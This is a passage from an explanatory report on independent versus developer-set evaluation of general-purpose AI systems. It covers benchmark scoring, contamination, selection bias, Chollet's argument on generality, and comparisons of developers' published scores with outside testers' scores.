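# Independent and developer-set evaluation of general-purpose AI systems

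## Who sets, runs and marks the tests of AI systems

A general-purpose AI system can do many different kinds of task. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (Stanford HAI, 2024), an account of a workshop on outside testing, gives ChatGPT, Claude and the image generator Stable Diffusion as examples. Each runs on a foundation model trained by its developer, the company or group that builds the system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as needing large amounts of data and computing power, and as the basis for many different applications. Some of their abilities were not deliberately built in, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, so people have to test a system to discover what it can do.

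Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that users and buyers commonly rely on the figures a developer publishes with a new system and run no tests of their own. The EU's AI Act also uses benchmark results to identify models that pose systemic risk. Many of these results come from the developers themselves. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) attribute this to developers holding the data, logs and model access that testing needs. Developers therefore largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it.

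A developer-set evaluation is a test that the system's developer chooses, designs, runs or marks. In an independent evaluation, the design, running, marking and publication are free of undue influence from the developer. Many real tests fall between the two.

### How a question becomes a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer items written by experts in fields from topology to linguistics, according to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on AI agents.

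To test a system on a short-answer chemistry question, for example, the tester's software sends it the question with instructions such as "reason step by step, then give one final answer". A marker, which may be a few lines of code, a person or a second language model, compares the final answer with the answer key and records 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not. After the last question, the software divides the number of correct answers by 2,500, the total number of questions, so each correct answer adds 0.04 of a percentage point to the score. A system with 1,000 correct answers scores 40%, and the developer publishes this figure in its announcement.

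A good deal of judgement goes into that 40%. Some answers in the key may be wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of this benchmark's chemistry and biology answers probably were, in an analysis that *Humanity's Last Exam* itself cites. The score also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Under a common rule, pass@k, an item counts as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If a system has a chance *p* of solving an item on each independent attempt, its expected score on that item is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.5, the same system's expected score is 0.5 with one attempt and about 0.94 with four.

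Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing budget to get the best performance from a system. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, warns that weak elicitation hides a system's abilities. It also warns against tuning prompts on the same items used for the final score, because the prompts may then suit those items and little else. The guide ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it recommends tuning on 70–80% of the items and reporting a score only from the rest.

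Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Developers gather much of that data from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. A system trained on the test questions may score higher than it would on new ones. The main defence is a held-out test, whose items testers do not share with developers before testing the system.

### Seven tasks, several hands

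Tests of AI systems are usually compared to human examinations. In those, a teacher prepares the pupil and another body sets the paper, so the person with a stake in the result does not choose the questions. The developer of an AI system does the teacher's job and often the examiner's as well. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI testing, told the workshop that Stanford HAI reported on that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Testing an AI system involves seven jobs, which different people can do: choosing what to measure, writing the items, keeping them secret, running the test, marking the answers, publishing the results and paying for the work.

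A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Careful marking cannot make up for choosing the wrong ability to test, or one that flatters the system. Testers differ in what they choose to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has prioritised misuse in chemistry, biology and cyber attack, effects on society, and systems that act on their own. In the 186 release reports that Reuel and colleagues examined, developers wrote little about social impacts, and less over time about bias and environmental impact.

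Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements for writing test items. A government institute can write the test itself, which keeps classified material safe but costs a lot. It can also hire experts to work alongside its staff. The institute or a developer can fund third parties to write tests on their own, which allows more room for experiment but less control over quality. Finally, the developer can write the test at low cost and with the best knowledge of the system, but it has an interest in a favourable result.

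A public body can keep the test items secret. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme that tests volunteers' models on data the developers have never seen, using common metrics and scoring, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the use of unseen data is meant to make the assessment more rigorous and objective than conventional public benchmarks.

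The body that runs a test may differ from the one that sets it. Under an agreement between Scale AI, a private company, and the US AI Safety Institute, the government can create benchmarks, Scale does the technical testing, and the developer decides whether the institute sees the results. Neither "independent" nor "developer-set" fully describes such a test.

Marking a chemistry question with one right answer seems mechanical. For open-ended work, testers increasingly use a language model to mark the answers, which gives a tester who controls the model's instructions considerable influence over the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare the model's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

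Developers often control the publication of results even when outsiders do the testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies, that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards. These are the documents that accompany a new system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that such cards sometimes do not name the outside evaluators.

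It is hard to classify testers as simply paid or unpaid. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it uses free access and tokens (units of paid computing) from the companies whose systems it tests. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether the developer pays an outside tester and whether it restricts what the tester may disclose, because readers need both facts to judge the result.

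### The evaluators

People in the field classify evaluators by their tie to the developer. The first party is the developer, a second party is a contractor working for it, and a third party is independent of it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats the three as points on a spectrum, which fits practice better than separate categories.

Developers do most of the routine evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes a typical process in which internal teams first assess what a system can do and then whether its safeguards are good enough. Third parties may confirm or supplement either stage. Reuel and colleagues found that only the developer can report with authority where the training data came from, what the system cost and who moderated content. Most rules also accept self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty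 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found it in 90 of 136 provisions, while 30 allow an independent third party.

Contractors bring skills that the developer lacks or wants more of. Some are specialist firms, and others are individual experts who do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. The distinction between contractors and third parties is unclear. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the phrase "independent, trusted third party assessments" for work by experts whom the company invites. Thurnherr and colleagues object that an organisation which needs repeat business from developers has a reason to keep them happy, whatever it is called.

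The non-profit METR evaluates some models in partnership with their developers and others independently. Of the fifteen evaluation reports it lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it marks twelve as partnerships with a developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Other outside groups, such as Epoch AI and the company Artificial Analysis, run public benchmarks after models are released, though *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* observes that people cite other figures more often.

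University researchers also tend to evaluate systems after release, and they study things that developers leave out. Reuel and colleagues collected 248 post-release evaluation sources, 211 of them wholly by third parties. They found that these sources covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than the developers' own reports did.

Government institutes can get access to models earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave the American and British institutes early versions of its o3 model. Both were to test its cyber and biological capabilities, and the British institute its chemical capabilities too. The institutes also test models together through a network of ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya. This network, which produced the guide on elicitation, was called the International Network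 of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. There is an unusually full record of who did what in its joint exercises.

### Authority over design, authority over infrastructure

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used that record to separate two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers and how. It has a higher level, over the framework (what counts as harm, which metrics apply, how to analyse results), and a lower one, over content (contributing items, data or languages to somebody else's framework). Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access on which the test runs. Crossing the two gives four positions:

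| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls the design** | Constrained independence: limited only by resources | Dependent innovation: designs a test but cannot run or sustain it alone |
| **Does not control the design** | Execution without design: runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: supplies data or labour |

Their definition of independence is also wider than the usual one. Evaluators must be free of undue influence from the developer and the infrastructure provider, and able to repeat the test and keep the work going.

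Kenya's role in the third joint exercise, in July 2025, shows why the distinction is useful. The exercise tested AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report it in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the strand on cybersecurity. Most of the fraud items came from public benchmarks, but Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones on topics such as phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the agents would need.

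Kenya contributed ten of the 79 fraud items. The pass rate is the share of items that human annotators mark as a pass, so those ten could move the fraud score by almost 13 percentage points. But the common framework defined a pass. For example, if a user asks an agent to find a fake passport, the agent passes only if it refuses outright, and fails even if it does only part of the job. Singapore ran the tests on its own platform, Moonshot, wrote the annotation guides and led the analysis. Kenyan staff translated items into Kiswahili, annotated the answers and are named among the report's authors, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. France, Korea and Australia also contributed to the design, and all three ran models.

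Problems with the marking gave Kenya a practical reason to want more control. The language models that marked the answers disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model, and in most risk categories the disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice bad marking in Kiswahili had little say over the marking instrument. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of labour caused the errors, and their records could not show that it did.

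The records also do not show that anyone shut Kenya out. Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises either, and both countries may have specialised by agreement. A role missing from a published report may still have existed. The twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied alongside the exercises call for similar caution. Control over design alone never brought these projects more than partial independence, but Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

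One of the twelve, the Uhura benchmark, also involved a developer. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, designed it by translating two English tests into six African languages. The team had to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial services to test their models, and it received free credits from OpenAI, where several of the co-authors worked. The team published independently, but it could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended its access.

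## The theoretical case for outside tests, and the case against

People who distrust developer-set tests often say that a company should not mark its own homework. The phrase covers three arguments. One is about motive, since a developer gains from a good result. Another is about knowledge, since a developer who has seen a test can prepare the system for it. The third is statistical, since publishing the best of many results gives a figure that is too high, even if the developer is honest and has never seen the questions. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

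### Incentive

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies cannot audit their own accounts and drug firms cannot approve their own drugs. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A developer gains money or reputation from a high score.
2. The developer makes choices that affect the score and that readers cannot see.
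3. People with a stake in a result tend to make unseen choices in their own favour, knowingly or not.
4. Developers' scores are therefore higher, on average, than a disinterested tester would get from the same system.

The selection of problems is one such unseen choice. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes a system's average performance as Σ *p*(μ)·E[*R*(μ)], where *R*(μ) is its score on problem μ and *p*(μ) is that problem's weight. He notes that when researchers pick the problems for testing their own method, they can shift the weights until the "average" is really the best case. Suppose a system would score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% on five sets of problems that matter equally to users, for an average of 60%. If the developer reports only the best two sets, the average is 75%, even though both scores are honest measurements.

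Step 1 does not hold for every test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes safety frameworks that require extra safeguards and a further risk assessment when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. A low score on a test for such an ability saves the developer time and money. Developers therefore have an incentive to get the convenient result, which may be a high or low score depending on the test.

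Disclosure weakens step 2. If a developer fixed its tests, prompts and scoring rules in advance and published them with all the results, few unseen choices would remain. Goldfarb and colleagues do not think this is enough. They call several companies' self-evaluations sophisticated and commendably transparent, but see a limit that no method removes, because each company is evaluating itself. Their objection concerns credibility, since the public can lack good reason to believe even a correct score. All five authors work for Forum AI, which builds evaluations of the kind they recommend, so the incentive argument applies to them too.

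Another argument for outside testing does not depend on developers' motives. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that many flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a system's safeguards), carry over from one company's systems to another's. Even an honest developer that studies only its own system has no way to warn the others. Longpre and colleagues therefore want standard flaw reports, legal protection for the researchers who file them, and a way to send each report to everyone the flaw affects.

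### Prior knowledge

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a given task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He argued that developers can increase a system's skill without increasing its intelligence, either by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores a great many situations with a good response to each, and treats a new situation like the nearest stored one. Such a table could master any video game for which its makers can generate unlimited data, but it would be no better at anything else.

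Researchers usually ask whether a system can handle cases missing from its own training data, an ability Chollet calls system-centric generalization. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. In effect, it counts the developer as part of the system. If an engineer studies an IQ puzzle, works out the trick and writes it into a program, the engineer has solved the puzzle and the program has only stored the solution.

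Hernández-Orallo had made a similar point earlier, writing that benchmarks in a way "evaluate the researchers, not their systems". He describes a technique called the "big switch", in which a program recognises which known problem it faces and runs a ready-made solution. The argument from prior knowledge then goes as follows:

1. A system shows generality only by handling tasks for which neither it nor its developer has prepared.
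2. A developer who knows the test tasks can prepare the system for them, and the score does not reveal how much of it came from preparation.
3. A score on a known test therefore cannot show generality, however high it is.

The system may still be general. The score just gives no way to tell.

Chollet also put the idea into mathematics. Let *H*(*s*) be the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *s*, and *H*(*s*|*t*) the length of the shortest program that does so when given *t*. For one task, he defines two quantities:

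- Generalization difficulty = *H*(solution | training solution, initial system) / *H*(solution)
- Priors = [*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | initial system)] / *H*(solution)

The "solution" is the shortest program that performs well enough on the test, and the "training solution" is the shortest one that performs best on the training examples. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, measured on the same scale. A task's contribution to measured intelligence is roughly skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience), and Chollet averages this over many tasks.

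A hypothetical example shows the effect of knowing the test. Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long. An unprepared system already holds 200 of those bits, so its priors are 0.2. Given the training solution as well, it still lacks 600 bits, so the generalization difficulty is 0.6. If training supplied 300 relevant bits, experience is 0.3, and the skill is multiplied by 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. If the developer has instead seen the task and stored the whole solution in the system, the test score is perfect. But the task adds almost nothing to measured intelligence, because priors rise to about 1 and generalization difficulty falls to about 0.

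### Secrecy and novelty

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles, to test developer-aware generalization. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. He published 800 of the puzzles and kept 200 private, because only a private set can strictly ensure that developers do not know the tasks.

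That condition depends on who knows the questions, regardless of who employs the person who wrote them. A sealed-off team inside a developer could meet it, while an outsider's benchmark that anyone can download does not. The argument therefore directly supports held-out tests. It supports outside testers only indirectly, because a company would find it hard to prove that one of its teams had kept the questions secret from another.

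A test can also be only partly new to a system. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a "semi-private" set of ARC puzzles, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so its developers knew the format but not the test items. Chollet had intended the training set for practice, and he called the result a new kind of adaptability for this family of models. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the benchmark's third version, warns that even carefully built fixed sets can become open to overfitting as more training data targets them. A system that overfits learns the peculiarities of particular examples instead of something that carries over to new ones.

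The third version replaces the grids with interactive environments whose rules and goals the system must discover. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test, run with Duke University, of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken. With a hand-built harness (software wrapped around a model to help it act), it scored 97.1% in an environment the harness's builders knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The builders' preparation did not carry over, as Chollet would expect, but the test covered only one model and two environments, which may also have differed in difficulty.

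Keeping tasks new takes a lot of work. Hernández-Orallo suggests using very large problem sets, generating problems with a program, or withholding the problems until the test. Chollet distrusts generators with fixed rules, because a developer can work out the rules or use the program to produce unlimited practice data. He prefers a constant supply of substantially new tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the benchmark's makers were building hundreds of new environments for its third version.

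Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, also hold that a general system must handle tasks its designers did not foresee. They want testers to measure adaptation, for example by comparing a system trained only on task Y with one trained on task X and then Y. But they think it is futile to look for a single test, or even a standard set of tests, because systems and the purposes of testing them differ too much. If they are right, an outside body with one fixed test would not solve the problem either.

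### Critics of Chollet's definition

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, criticizes the mathematics. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists usually ignore, but that amount can matter a great deal in a ratio. For example, suppose a task's generalization difficulty is 1/100 in one language. In a language where both lengths are a million bits greater, the ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, which moves the same task from one end of the scale to the other. No program can calculate *H* in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed error, so nobody could calculate the real counterpart of my invented example exactly.

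Gurevich does not think this invalidates the approach. He treats the formulas as inspiration and finds it hard to deny that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence. The argument about developers depends only on the informal definition.

Other critics doubt that the definition captures intelligence. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that the definition centres on humans and assumes that a learner learns at a constant rate. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), tests in this tradition risk measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet openly chose human intelligence as his reference point, and he conceded in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything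 outside ARC. These are serious objections to ARC as a measure of intelligence, but they do not show that a test known in advance is evidence of how a system handles unfamiliar tasks.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop intelligence as a target. They observe that models' ARC scores do not track their standing on LMArena, a leaderboard based on human preferences. They would instead target generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. By this definition, it does not matter how a system achieved its performance, so a developer who prepares it for every task that users care about has made it more general.

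But no test contains every task. Dhar and colleagues imagine a robot that an engineer has prepared for handball and badminton but that fails at polo. If a developer prepares a system for the sampled tasks, its score on them will overstate its average score on the rest. So their definition, like Chollet's, requires test tasks that the developer did not specifically prepare the system for, though for a different reason.

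The argument has less force for narrow products. Chollet accepts that a score on a known task is a good measure when that task is all the user wants. For example, a firm that needs software to read one standard form can test the software on that form.

### Selection

Suppose a developer trains *N* equally able versions of a system, tests each once and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the versions' true ability θ plus some luck. If the luck is independent, follows a normal distribution and has standard deviation σ, the expected published score is

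θ + σ·*e*(*N*),

where *e*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With one version, good and bad luck cancel out on average. With several, the developer keeps the luckiest, and the published score is too high by σ·*e*(*N*).

| Versions tested | *e*(*N*) | Expected gain with noise of 2 points | Expected gain with noise of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
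| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

With noise of 2 points, picking the best of ten versions raises the score by about 3 points, and picking the best of 27 raises it by about 4, with no gain in ability. Noise of that size is realistic. If a system can answer half of all possible questions correctly, its score will have a standard deviation of 2 points on a random set of 625 questions and 1 point on a set of 2,500.

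Real versions break the assumptions in two ways. They resemble one another, so they tend to be lucky on the same questions. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the gain from picking the best of 27 falls from 4 points to 2. Versions also differ in ability, so the top scorer tends to be better than average. If true ability varies among the 27 versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, as large as the noise, the winner's score will be about 5.7 points above the average version's ability, with half of the difference due to higher ability and half to luck.

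This can happen even when the questions are secret, because the developer needs only to see the scores and choose among them, as it can when a leaderboard lets it try out private variants. The remedy is to limit the number of attempts, publish all of them, or test the chosen version once more on fresh questions and report that result. Outside testers need the same discipline, since trying ten prompts and reporting the best score is the same error.

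### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Publishing the best of *N* is a mild case, because choosing by score weakens the link between score and ability without changing the systems. Preparing a system for a known test goes further, because it changes the system. Chollet gives the example of Kaggle, a data-science contest site where winning models are often too specialised to work on the real problem behind the contest.

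In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people and institutions use a number to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Score inflation in schools is a familiar example. Campbell's law is closest to the incentive argument, since it depends on what people stand to gain. Neither law gives the size of the distortion, which has to come from a calculation like the one above or from data.

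### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, mainly because internal teams know their systems and how they were made. That knowledge helps them elicit what a system can do. If outsiders testing for dangerous abilities fail to elicit them, the system could look safe.

Some tests also need resources that few outsiders have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain it to be dangerously capable in biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI did the retraining itself, saying that the infrastructure and expertise are rare outside major AI companies. Outside assessors reviewed the methods and results over several weeks, and their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

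This was a reasonable division of work, but reviewing a test is weaker than repeating it. The Forum acknowledges that reviewing a method cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs it. It also reports that repeating a developer's test often reveals mistakes in the original run, unexpected sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, or biased scoring. However, it says that an exact repeat needs a nearly identical model and full records, which may contain company secrets. It adds that few organisations can do the work well, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

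Developers can also test during training, as often as they like, and correct weaknesses while the system is still changing. Bieger and colleagues note that evaluators in a laboratory can reset and adjust a system at will, while someone who has only the finished product cannot. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions before release since GPT-4, but occasional access does not replace routine checks. Routine checks also create more opportunity for selection, since each round gives the developer another set of scores to choose from. They are useful for building a system, but to serve as evidence for the public they need to be supplemented by a final test that was not used in development.

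Security is another reason to keep some testing in-house. Testers may need a version of the system without its safeguards, and OpenAI grants such access only under strict controls. Yet the Forum accepts that outsiders may be especially useful in classified fields, where developers can lack the necessary data or expertise. For some dangerous subjects, a government laboratory may be the safer place to test.

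Outsiders can also write bad tests, as the doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam show, so independent tests need checking too. Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test questions secret so that developers cannot train for them, but this also stops other people from checking the questions. They publish their standards and how well their experts agree. Agreement on whether AI answers about the news were neutral was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

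### What data could show

If self-interest biases developers' scores, a developer should report higher scores for its own system than outsiders do on the same test, and the gap should shrink when the developer discloses its testing choices in advance. The gap alone does not prove bias, because better elicitation by the developer would also produce one. Tests of dangerous abilities could separate the two explanations. Better elicitation should raise the developer's score above the outsider's, while a motive to avoid costly safeguards should push it below. Self-interest also becomes the more likely explanation if a developer regularly reports lower scores for rivals' systems than outsiders do, since it has no special knowledge of those systems.

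If knowing the questions in advance raises scores, then scores should fall when testers replace known questions with new ones of equal difficulty, whoever runs the test. Systems finished before the original questions were written should show no such drop. Without this comparison, a drop might only mean that the new questions are harder.

Selection should make the published version's score fall by a predictable amount when testers give it fresh questions. The fall should grow slowly with the number of versions tried and halve when the test has four times as many questions. It is also limited, because *e*(*N*) is never more than √(2 ln *N*). With noise of 2 points, a developer would have to try more than a trillion versions to gain 15 points by luck alone, so a drop that large needs another explanation.

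An outside evaluator who reruns the developer's questions can detect only some of the problems that can inflate a developer's reported score. If the system was prepared for those questions, or the tested version happened to suit them, the rerun will be inflated in the same way. Using new questions removes both advantages.

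## Developers' scores compared with outsiders' scores on the same test

The most direct check on a developer's score is for an outsider to run the same model on the same benchmark. If the two scores differ, the cause must be chance, the version of the model, or the way each side ran, marked and reported the test. The two main collections of these paired scores seem to disagree. In one, no model's gap was large enough to rule out chance, while in the other, developers' scores were on average five percentage points higher than outsiders'.

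### Eight models on one science test

Epoch AI, a research institute, compared developers' published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in PhD-level science. For each of eight developers, it chose the best model it had tested itself. It took the published scores mostly from the developers' papers, blog posts and model documentation.

For each model, Epoch calculated a *z* value by subtracting its own score from the published one and dividing the result by the standard error of its own score. Epoch counted a difference as significant if *z* was above 1.96 or below −1.96, which should happen by chance one time in twenty. For OpenAI's GPT-5, *z* was (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or about 0.55. Every model's *z* was between −1 and 1.

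| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, but its test could easily have missed a small overstatement. The standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. A test with a standard error of 2.7 points would miss a 3-point inflation about four times in five.

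Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's. One of the two lower scores is for Mistral Large. Mistral had published no GPQA score for that model, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers published themselves, six are higher than Epoch's. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, six or more of seven would be higher about once in 16 tries, so this is only weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be higher.

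Pooling the seven models gives a better estimate of the gap, which averages 1.1 points. If the models' errors are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. A general inflation of 5 points on GPQA Diamond is therefore unlikely, but 2 or 3 points is still possible.

Much of Epoch's standard error comes from chance in which 198 questions the benchmark contains. Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so comparing their models' answers question by question would remove that source of error and give a more precise test. Developers would have to publish those answers, not just the total scores.

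### A mean gap of five points

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) presents a larger comparison by Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). Donahue collected 194 pairs of scores, each with a developer's and an outsider's score for the same model and benchmark. The developer's score was 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55.

The gaps vary widely around the average. If the calculation treated the 194 pairs as independent, the width of the interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Many developers' scores must therefore be close to or below the outsider's, while some are far above it. The distribution is also skewed towards large positive gaps, which pull the mean above the median.

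This may explain an inconsistency in the project's own account. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. It calls this gap of 0.2 points "typical of the overall mean", but the mean is 5.0 points, 25 times larger. The gap could be close to the median, and it fits Epoch's finding of small gaps on GPQA.

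The way the pairs were matched is a bigger problem. Different sources use different names for the same model or benchmark, so Donahue had a language model group the names and then check the doubtful matches. The project grades a pair Gold if the model, benchmark and method all match, Silver if one of them is uncertain, and Bronze if the methods are known to differ. It discards a pair only if the model or benchmark differs. It describes the 194 pairs as having passed a check on method, which seems inconsistent with having a grade for pairs whose methods differ. If the average includes Bronze pairs, it mixes the effect of who ran the test with the effect of how they ran it.

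Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method. One of the serious ones was a bias towards the reasoning variants of models, which reason at length before answering. If the developer tested a model's reasoning variant and the outsider tested the ordinary one, the gap between their scores is little evidence of whether the developer was honest. Only 15 benchmarks had enough pairs of scores to compare.

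The project found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. Its main page gives a *p* value of 0.29, and Donahue (2026), in *About This Project*, gives 0.13, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This weakens the idea that Chinese developers' figures are uniquely unreliable, but the gaps vary so much that the project could have missed a modest difference between the two groups.

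Epoch's and Donahue's results can both be right. GPQA Diamond is simple to run, with fixed questions and four possible answers, so two honest testers have little to do differently. Other benchmarks leave testers far more choices. The 5.0 points are best read as the average gap between published and outside scores across a mixed group of tests, with several causes that Donahue's data cannot separate.

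### Most scores have no second source

These comparisons cover a small part of what developers and others publish. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. That party was often an outsider. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on benchmarks for AI agents and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

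The rate of disagreement between parties depends on which cases are counted. Reuel and colleagues flagged scores that differed by more than 5%. They flagged 7.2% of the combinations with several parties, but 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same metric.

The second figure includes cases in which the developer's score is lower, and its 5% threshold does not account for sampling error, so it is not the share of developers' scores that outsiders contradict. Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same set-up varied about as much. On a test of that size, two careful organisations can get scores more than 5 points apart by chance alone.

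Developers also tend to leave out the details that would explain a disagreement. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both a developer and an outsider had reported scores. They checked whether the reports included basic settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from run to run, and the maximum length of an answer. Outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average, while developers reported none.

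Technical reports similarly lack outside evidence. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Developers reran the competing models under one set-up for eight reports, and copied some or all of the competitors' scores from elsewhere for 22. Copying makes it harder to test whether developers understate their rivals' scores, because a copied score may be another company's own figure.

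Two language models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a program checked that the quotations they relied on were real. No human had checked the coding, but the first two models agreed fairly well on these items. The sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because it left out AI models without a linked research paper.

### How honest choices move a score

A tester has to make a series of decisions before a model answers the first question. Each decision has several defensible options, and the choice can change the score.

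The first decision is which version of the model to test. A developer may have an unreleased version, or one with a higher reasoning setting than customers can buy. In September 2026 OpenAI changed the score of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal version of a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI then considered restoring the lower score, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that was not commercially available. Both scores could be correct, but only the lower one was for a configuration that customers could use.

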